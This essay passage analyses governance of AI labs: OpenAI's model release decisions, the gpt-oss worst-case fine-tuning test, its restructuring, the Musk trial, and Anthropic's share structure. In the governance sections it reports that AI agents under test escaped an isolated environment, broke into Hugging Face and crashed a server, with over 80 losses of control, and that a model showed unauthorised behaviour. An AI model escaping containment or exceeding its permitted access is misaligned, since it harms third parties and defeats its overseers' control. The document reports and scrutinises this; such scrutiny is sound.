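In April 2026 Altman called the fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", and he was probably right about GPT-2 itself. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) put the cost of training a comparable model at about $20, and much larger models were by then free to download. But nobody knew this in February 2019, and OpenAI gathered its evidence that people were not misusing the model during the months it waited. Looking back in 2024, Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, drew a comparison with financial traders, who can be right about where a market is going but wrong about when. Altman's verdict also leaves out the symbolic purpose of the delay, which never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous.

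### GPT-3 becomes a product

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a service. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing it:

1. Selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large that few organisations other than big companies could run them.
3. A service let OpenAI respond to misuse, which is hard once people have the weights.

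OpenAI's first reason was money, which the Charter had not given as a reason to publish less. The second reason explains why OpenAI would offer a service, but not why it would withhold the weights, since it could have done both.

The safety reason is a good one. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and could cut off those who used the model for harassment, spam or deception. Four years later, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The companies could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies. Still, outsiders mostly noticed that OpenAI now wanted to sell technology it had once withheld for fear of misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opens with this contrast.

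Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in mid-2019, while the GPT-2 releases were still under way, and licensed GPT-3 in September 2020. OpenAI (2020) did not call the licence exclusive and stressed that customers could keep using the API as before. Microsoft announced the same day that it would "exclusively license" the model. The two statements are compatible, since API customers never receive a copy of the model. But an exclusive licence presumably also stopped OpenAI from publishing GPT-3's weights, whatever it later thought of the risk.

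*OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) said that a lab that was supposed to benefit humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". That is unfair, because OpenAI also offered access through an API, for which it had received tens of thousands of applications. A better criticism is that OpenAI should be able to revise a safety decision as evidence comes in, but it had now committed to part of this one in a deal with an investor.

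### GPT-4 and the missing details

OpenAI had told other researchers how it built GPT-2 and how large it was. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes test results but omits the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to give more details to outside advisers, who would help it weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

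Here OpenAI publicly cited competition as a reason, which it had not done with GPT-2 or GPT-3. Sutskever, by then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was a more pressing reason than safety, but that safety would matter more as models improved. This fits his 2016 email, in which he expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building advanced AI.

The safety and competitive reasons for withholding details are hard to separate in this case. Someone who wants to write phishing emails gains nothing from learning how many processors OpenAI used. The details would have been useful mostly to other well-funded laboratories. OpenAI could argue that helping those laboratories would speed up a dangerous race, but it would also have had reason to withhold the details if it cared only about revenue.

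### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general argument for releasing models as products "iterative deployment". In a 2024 comment to a US government agency, it defined this as gradually giving people access to increasingly capable AI, so that they can use it and society can adjust.

The argument has two parts. First, OpenAI cannot predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so it has to observe how they use it in practice. After nearly two years of running the API, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Second, the rest of society, including schools, banks and legislators, needs time to get used to each level of capability and will cope better with a series of modest steps than with a single large one.

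Altman traces the strategy to GPT-2, but in 2019 it was OpenAI's critics who argued that society adapts through exposure. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish GPT-2, compares the model to Photoshop. It argues that faked photographs are now useful mainly for pranks because everyone knows photographs can be fake. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* opposes release, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

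Iterative deployment defines a commercial launch as a safety measure. A launch that goes well gives the public a useful product and some experience, while one that goes badly teaches the developer something about misuse. Because either outcome seems to confirm that launching was right, the theory on its own gives a company no way to decide when to hold back. The company that sells the product also decides how large the next step should be, and the people harmed by its releases have no say in that decision.

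OpenAI can partly answer this, since Altman does not offer iterative deployment as the only safety strategy. The company also has a board committee that can halt a release and a Preparedness Framework, its own rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. A developer can also correct or withdraw a service. These points seem enough to defend gradual access in general, but not any particular speed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and published findings along the way. It began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), and by 7 October it was rolling GPT-6 out to ChatGPT users worldwide.

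### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

After GPT-2, OpenAI continued to release the weights of some models, such as CLIP, which matches images to text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it released no weights for a new language model until 5 August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model has nearly 80 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019.

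OpenAI's stated reasons were partly commercial. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that start-ups and developers wanted models they could customise and run on their own premises with full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI also cited governments that cannot let data leave the country, and said it wanted people to build AI "on American rails". Altman told Fortune that he wanted "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible", and he gives a similar reason for the company's closed products. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, he had written on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

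OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. It had released GPT-2 under a similarly permissive licence with a request to use the model "responsibly", though Shevlane doubts anyone could enforce this request. The gpt-oss models are open-weight but do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, because OpenAI did not publish the training data or the training code. Even so, "oss" is the usual abbreviation for open source software, and Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) also calls them open source.

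OpenAI had planned the release for June but delayed it twice. The Decoder reported that Altman attributed the first delay to unexpected progress in research. In July he delayed it again for more safety tests.

The main test was meant to show how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it to do harm. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI had recommended testing open-weight models both as released and in the forms a malicious user could feasibly give them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method, malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag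 challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below the Preparedness Framework's High level. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much. The researchers said these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

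OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was much better than what it had for GPT-2, when it largely watched forums and waited. The test measured a capability before the release, using more computing power and skill than most attackers have. But it measured only what people could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and the weights will still be around when training methods improve. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and made the decision, though three outside groups of experts reviewed the method.

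OpenAI's framework could have blocked the release of gpt-oss. Under the version OpenAI described in 2024, the company would not deploy a model rated High unless safeguards reduced the risk to Medium, which is very hard to do with open weights. Because gpt-oss was rated below High, we don't know whether OpenAI would have followed this rule.

OpenAI's open-weight models do not seem to have led the world to build on American AI. The service OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

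### What Microsoft's contracts allowed

In October 2025, nearly three months after gpt-oss came out, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms for their partnership. One was that OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria."

"Now able" suggests that the earlier agreement had limited such releases. It cannot have banned them all, since OpenAI had already published Whisper and gpt-oss. Microsoft may have consented to those releases, or the old terms may have covered only certain models. Warren (2025), in *OpenAI's open language model is imminent*, expected gpt-oss to strain the partnership because companies other than Microsoft would be able to host it. The phrase "requisite capability criteria" is vague. It most likely sets a ceiling, since Microsoft would lose most if OpenAI gave away a model as good as the ones Microsoft sells, but the wording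 could also allow for a minimum standard.

Microsoft had negotiated over what OpenAI could give the public and, unlike the public, could presumably sue if OpenAI broke the terms.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) describes this as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others and sell its products through any cloud provider. This probably removes one obstacle to publishing weights, though it does not require OpenAI to publish any.

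The April terms also made the Charter's definition of AGI matter less. Under the October terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft says the payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". OpenAI's September announcement that GPT-6 Astra meaningfully approximates AGI, reported by Ruberry, therefore had no effect on them.

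### Releases in 2026

OpenAI has released some open-weight models since gpt-oss. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that other companies can use to check content against their own rules. Its most capable models have stayed closed. The releases OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 include GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and an image generator, and it described none of them as open-weight.

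For these models, the argument has moved from whether to publish the weights to who may use the service and when, mainly because of cybersecurity. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets vetted security professionals do work the safeguards would otherwise block. According to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026), OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the request of the US government, which was worried about misuse, and released it to the public in July.

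OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began a phased rollout with stronger safeguards two days later.

In 2024 OpenAI said it would not deploy a Critical model, or even train one, unless safeguards reduced the risk to Medium. Its revised framework treats Critical as a level of capability that requires stronger safeguards. The earlier rule sounds stricter, but the difference may be smaller than it seems, because good safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. Still, OpenAI wrote both versions and was free to replace the first before it had a model that would have tested it.

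Under either version, OpenAI could hardly publish Astra's weights, because the safeguards it relies on to sell the model safely include monitoring and account controls that run on its own machines.

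## OpenAI's restructuring and the Musk trial: who can enforce a mission

After OpenAI took its first outside investors in 2019, those investors and the public its charity existed to serve could want different things from a model release. OpenAI's directors, two attorneys general and Elon Musk have since tried to hold the company to its mission, with very different legal powers.

### How the profit cap worked

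A charity has no shares to sell, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and kept the subsidiary under the charity's formal control. According to law professors Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, investors could earn up to 100 times their original investment, and anything above that went to the charity.

Suppose investors put in $1 billion, so that they can take out at most $100 billion. If the business pays out $60 billion over its life, they keep all of it and the charity gets nothing. If it pays out $500 billion, they stop at $100 billion and the charity gets the other $400 billion. (This ignores employees' shares and gives every investor the highest cap.)

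The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, as a company that built AGI might well do. Below the cap, investors had the usual reasons to prefer models that customers must pay for and rivals cannot copy.

OpenAI had concluded by then that it needed billions of dollars a year. Altman testified in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion. Another witness at the trial agreed that commercial AI products need enormous computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", as the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. The Charter partly supports her, since it counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps others to build beneficial AGI. OpenAI could answer that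 a laboratory without leading models of its own would have little influence over other developers' models.

### The board dismisses Altman

Under this structure, the charity's directors could dismiss the head of the business, and their stated duty was to humanity. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

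Helen Toner, one of those directors, explained the decision at the 2026 trial. Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that she blamed a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any single act. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She said this hadn't surprised her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and that it led her to believe Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

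Launching ChatGPT was probably the most important release decision OpenAI had made up to that time. The board had the authority to stop the launch, but at least one director did not know it was planned. OpenAI's commitments to humanity did little to constrain the decision, because nothing in practice made the chief executive bring a launch to the board, which was responsible for those commitments.

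Murray and Andhov conclude from the episode that commercial interests prevailed over the mission. This seems right about who won, but the episode supports only limited conclusions. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The board never tried to block a model in 2023, so nobody knows whether it could have. Its legal power over Altman proved ineffective once employees and investors refused to accept his dismissal. A board that halted a popular and profitable release might face the same opposition.

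### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its charity's control of the business. A new PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations, while the charity would hire its own staff and fund work in areas such as health care and education, according to the announcement quoted in Not For Private Gain. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Under Delaware law Jennings represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the two officials with prompting OpenAI to keep the charity in control instead. The department has an interest in presenting its own work favorably, but OpenAI did change its plan during the reviews, in the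 direction the officials wanted.

OpenAI completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation owned 26% of the PBC, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and employees the remaining 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation can appoint the PBC's whole board because it holds a special class of stock, Class N.

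The restructuring removed the profit cap. In the example above, the charity would have received nothing from a $60 billion payout under the cap, but a 26% share would give it $15.6 billion. From a $500 billion payout, it would receive $130 billion instead of $400 billion. The charity gave up most of its claim on very large payouts, but it gets more than it would have under the cap if the total is below about $135 billion, and it can begin spending the money sooner.

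In return for not opposing the plan, both attorneys general obtained commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement, and these are the terms that bear most on release decisions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and must approve any change to the PBC's mission and, with narrow exceptions, any new stock that can vote on directors.
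- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, whose chair may not sit on the PBC's board. Within a year, at least one more director must also serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- The PBC publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
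- The Foundation gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the PBC's mission or control.

The second term departs furthest from the balancing that ordinary PBC law requires. If OpenAI's directors faced the imaginary Larkfield board's vote and it counted as a safety issue, they would have to ignore the $900 million in revenue. Barring directors from considering profit partly answers Alnoor Ebrahim's worry about holding the boards accountable for safety, but they must still decide what benefits humanity.

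OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety issue. That matters for decisions like withholding the details of GPT-4, for which it cited both safety and competition. A board could treat such a decision as a safety issue, in which case competition is irrelevant, or as a commercial one, in which case competition is a good reason.

The agreement also does not mention open source, model weights or publishing research. Its closest link to openness is the Charter, which the PBC must keep public and, according to Delaware, use in carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to provide some "public goods" but does not promise to release models. So the conditions can help someone who wants OpenAI to withhold a model, but are almost no help to someone who wants it to release one.

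The Foundation's control has gaps. The agreement describes its right to appoint directors as exclusive, but not its right to remove them, so stockholders might also be able to remove directors. The Foundation keeps control only while it holds its Class N stock, which its own board may decide to give up. The 21 days' notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto. Only he and OpenAI are parties to the California agreement, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it can complain to him but must rely on him to act.

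### The power to stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee is a small group of the Foundation's directors, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Paragraph 11 of the California agreement gives it authority to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Paragraph 9 adds "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, which the PBC and the Foundation must write into a contract. OpenAI has not published that contract.

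Under the Preparedness Framework, as Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. It is unclear whether every major release must wait for the committee's approval or whether the committee has to notice a problem and step in. That difference is important after the ChatGPT launch.

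The committee has used its power. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that the committee's requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, usually a harsh critic, counts this as compliance. His testimony is some of the best evidence from OpenAI that a governance text changed a release decision, since somebody other than the chief executive asked for a delay and got one.

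The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee delayed, when, for how long and why. The committee's authority comes from a board resolution of September 2024, so if the delays came before October 2025, the attorneys general's agreement preserved a power the committee was already using rather than creating a new one. A chief executive's record of accepting every request also doesn't show how he would respond to one he strongly opposed.

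OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, the day before its executives were due to meet President Trump about AI. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It is not known whether the committee played any part in the delay.

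The most serious safety failure of the year happened during testing, not a release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired before resuming its cybersecurity tests three days later. The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", so it could in principle have intervened, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

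The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the PBC. Kolter said about 200 people worked on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the PBC, so the committee gets its information largely from the organisation it is supposed to check.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce a charity's mission, but this claim gave Musk a way to do so because it concerned his own $38 million in donations. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves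 and that Microsoft had helped them break the trust.

According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury had to consider whether the founders' communications had created such a trust and whether Altman and Brockman broke it when they restructured the company. Murray and Andhov describe the founding deal as a commitment to open source, but the certificate of incorporation was much vaguer. The arguments at trial were mostly about profit and control.

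Musk told the jury that the case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." He said he did not object to a for-profit arm as such, but that Altman and Brockman had let it overshadow the charity and had become rich from it. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

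OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have the company for himself. Musk admitted that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but said that new shareholders would have diluted his share over time, as happened at Tesla (PBS, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). The admission damages his account of his motives more than his legal claim. If the founders did create a trust, Musk's wish to run the business would not entitle Altman and Brockman to breach it.

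The jury never reached that issue. On 18 May, after about two hours, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk had three years to sue, and he testified that he had concluded only in late 2022 that his co-founders were "betraying their promise", which would have put his suit well within the limit. But OpenAI had publicly created the capped-profit company and taken Microsoft's first billion in 2019, and had publicly licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in 2020, all more than three years before he sued.

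The time limit for suing makes a mission harder to enforce. Companies usually drift from a purpose in steps, and the first steps look minor. A donor who sues after the first one has little evidence of a breach, but may miss the deadline by waiting for stronger evidence. Murray and Andhov draw a similar lesson about relying on private individuals to police nonprofits.

Musk said on social media that he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The judge thought he would struggle, because the date on which he should have known is a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Even a successful appeal would probably be about timing, and deciding whether OpenAI broke its founding promise would take another trial.

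Even if Musk had won, OpenAI might not have become more open. He wanted $150 billion for charitable purposes, Altman off the board and the for-profit structure undone. Those remedies would have changed who controls OpenAI and who profits from it, but the new controllers would still have decided what to publish.

Musk's own AI company, xAI, began in 2023 as a Nevada PBC and gave up that status in 2024, the year he sued OpenAI. This shows that little stops a PBC's owners from dropping the status when they no longer want it. It doesn't help OpenAI legally, since xAI was never a charity and had no donors to betray.

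### A year under the agreement

By September 2026 the Foundation's board had ten members, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He votes only on the Foundation's board but may observe the PBC's meetings. His appointment met the agreement's requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

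The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published to mark the anniversary, found that on control of the PBC, OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". The critics regard Christiano's appointment as public relations after the Hugging Face attack. The OpenAI Foundation presented it as part of the structure agreed in 2025, and called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The timing favours the critics, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have found a director less likely to embarrass it.

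The overlap between the boards is more a practical problem than a legal one. On safety issues, directors must consider only the mission on both boards, so their duties should not conflict. But the Foundation's board is supposed to supervise the PBC's board, and the nine people who sit on both are now supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the charity better than the original plan would have. She also says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

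Some directors have a personal financial stake. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors serving before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run Nubank and BNY, which are corporate customers of OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The agreement requires a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, but the board itself decides which outside interests could compromise a director's judgment.

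The critics and the company also disagree about safety staff. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, the last just before the Hugging Face attack. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research from two of those teams. Both accounts can be true, and without figures over time, outsiders can't tell whether the work has shrunk or moved to other teams.

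The Foundation's other job is to give money away. At the end of 2025, its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, of which $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. It made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those grants equalled about 0.025% of the value of its interest in OpenAI.

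The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned the shares for only two months of the year, and shares in a private company are hard to spend. Its later plans are much larger. It announced a $25 billion commitment when it restructured, and in March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. But at that pace the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. Not For Private Gain finds the pace especially strange because Altman expected OpenAI to have something he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

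If the Foundation starts spending billions, people could more easily forget its other role. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". OpenAI proposed a similar division of labour in 2024, and the attorneys general resisted it. A grant to a hospital may well benefit humanity, but it doesn't affect which models OpenAI releases.

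### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up the profits from its risky practices.

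OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The critics rely heavily on those reports, but Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's senior staff were already supposed to meet his office every quarter and keep it informed.

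OpenAI has also been careful about which of its promises the state can enforce. Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has kept. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards, and it covers models that only OpenAI's own staff use. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop development and applies mostly to models that outsiders can use.

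The first page of Bonta's complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could also use against a company that had made no commitment to public benefit. His suit therefore does not depend on either framework or on OpenAI's charitable purpose.

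## Anthropic's corporate structure: a stated purpose, a trust and a stock market listing

Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and only its stockholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against purpose. Because it was never a charity, no attorney general supervises its mission the way those of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's. Anthropic has tried to make up for this limited outside oversight by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings for the sale show who can overrule whom.

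### The purpose clause

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation states the company's specific public benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" (quoted in loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

The clause does not define its key terms. "Responsibly" could mean testing a model before selling it, or not selling it at all. "Long term" lets the directors put the interests of people who will be alive in fifty years ahead of those of current customers, if they think the two conflict. "Humanity" includes both people who could benefit from a cheap model, such as a clinic's patients, and people who could be harmed by one, such as patients at a hospital that a criminal uses it to attack.

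The clause covers building and maintaining AI but doesn't mention releasing, publishing or sharing it. OpenAI's first certificate mentioned distribution and promised to "seek to open source technology". Anthropic's purpose contains no such promise, so critics can't accuse the company of retreating from one. A director who wants to withhold a model can cite the word "responsibly", but a researcher who wants Claude's weights can't cite anything in the clause.

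The purpose favors building AI more clearly than it favors releasing or withholding it. Directors who decided that nobody should develop advanced AI would probably have to amend the certificate, or argue that the word "maintain" was enough to satisfy the purpose.

### Who holds which votes

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Its prospectus, which describes the offering to buyers, divides the stock into five classes.

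| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT, which holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
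| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, or a little over 1% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share, which carries the 50.1%. Issuing new stock does not dilute that percentage. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its vote follows the Class A votes. The 50.1% ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks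 Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve this control before the filing.

The final prospectus gives the board seven seats, which Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, divides like this:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The LTBT |
| 1 | The LTBT, but it needs an additional approval |
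| 3 | Stockholders in the general vote, where the founders have 50.1% |

The LTBT has had the right to elect four directors, a majority of Anthropic's board, since February 2026, but it has not always used it. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it elected, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, more than four months later. The trust's other directors at that time were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The remaining three directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred stock had elected. loops notes that the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie between the six directors.

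### The investors

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By the blogger Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had raised $141 billion in total by October and still had $131 billion of it.

Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq exchange raised nearly as much again. The shares sold for $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*), and began trading on 19 November. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that the public paid, and existing shareholders who sold stock received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold another $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and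 the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. After fees, it expected to keep about $117 billion.

Five of those seven companies already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. All the shares they bought are Class N, as are the older holdings of Amazon and Google. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the sale and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus. Neither company elects any of Anthropic's directors.

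Anthropic's suppliers get more influence from their contracts than from their shares. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the chips Anthropic leases from it, usually at 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, though only $10 billion of further funding remained on offer after its purchase in November. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't work out whether it would lose the funding by withholding a model. Zinner rightly adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

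Anthropic's computing bills may be the stronger pressure. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, and had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's pace, so Anthropic needs to keep selling models. But only about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September, and the $117 billion from the listing would cover about 20 months at that rate. The listing therefore made it easier for Anthropic to afford a delay in the short run.

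Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund and given it about 5% of the company, as Lichtenberg reported. The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. All are Class N shares, so the fund has no say in who runs Anthropic. By contrast, OpenAI's Foundation both owns a large stake in the business and appoints its board.

### What Anthropic told investors about profit

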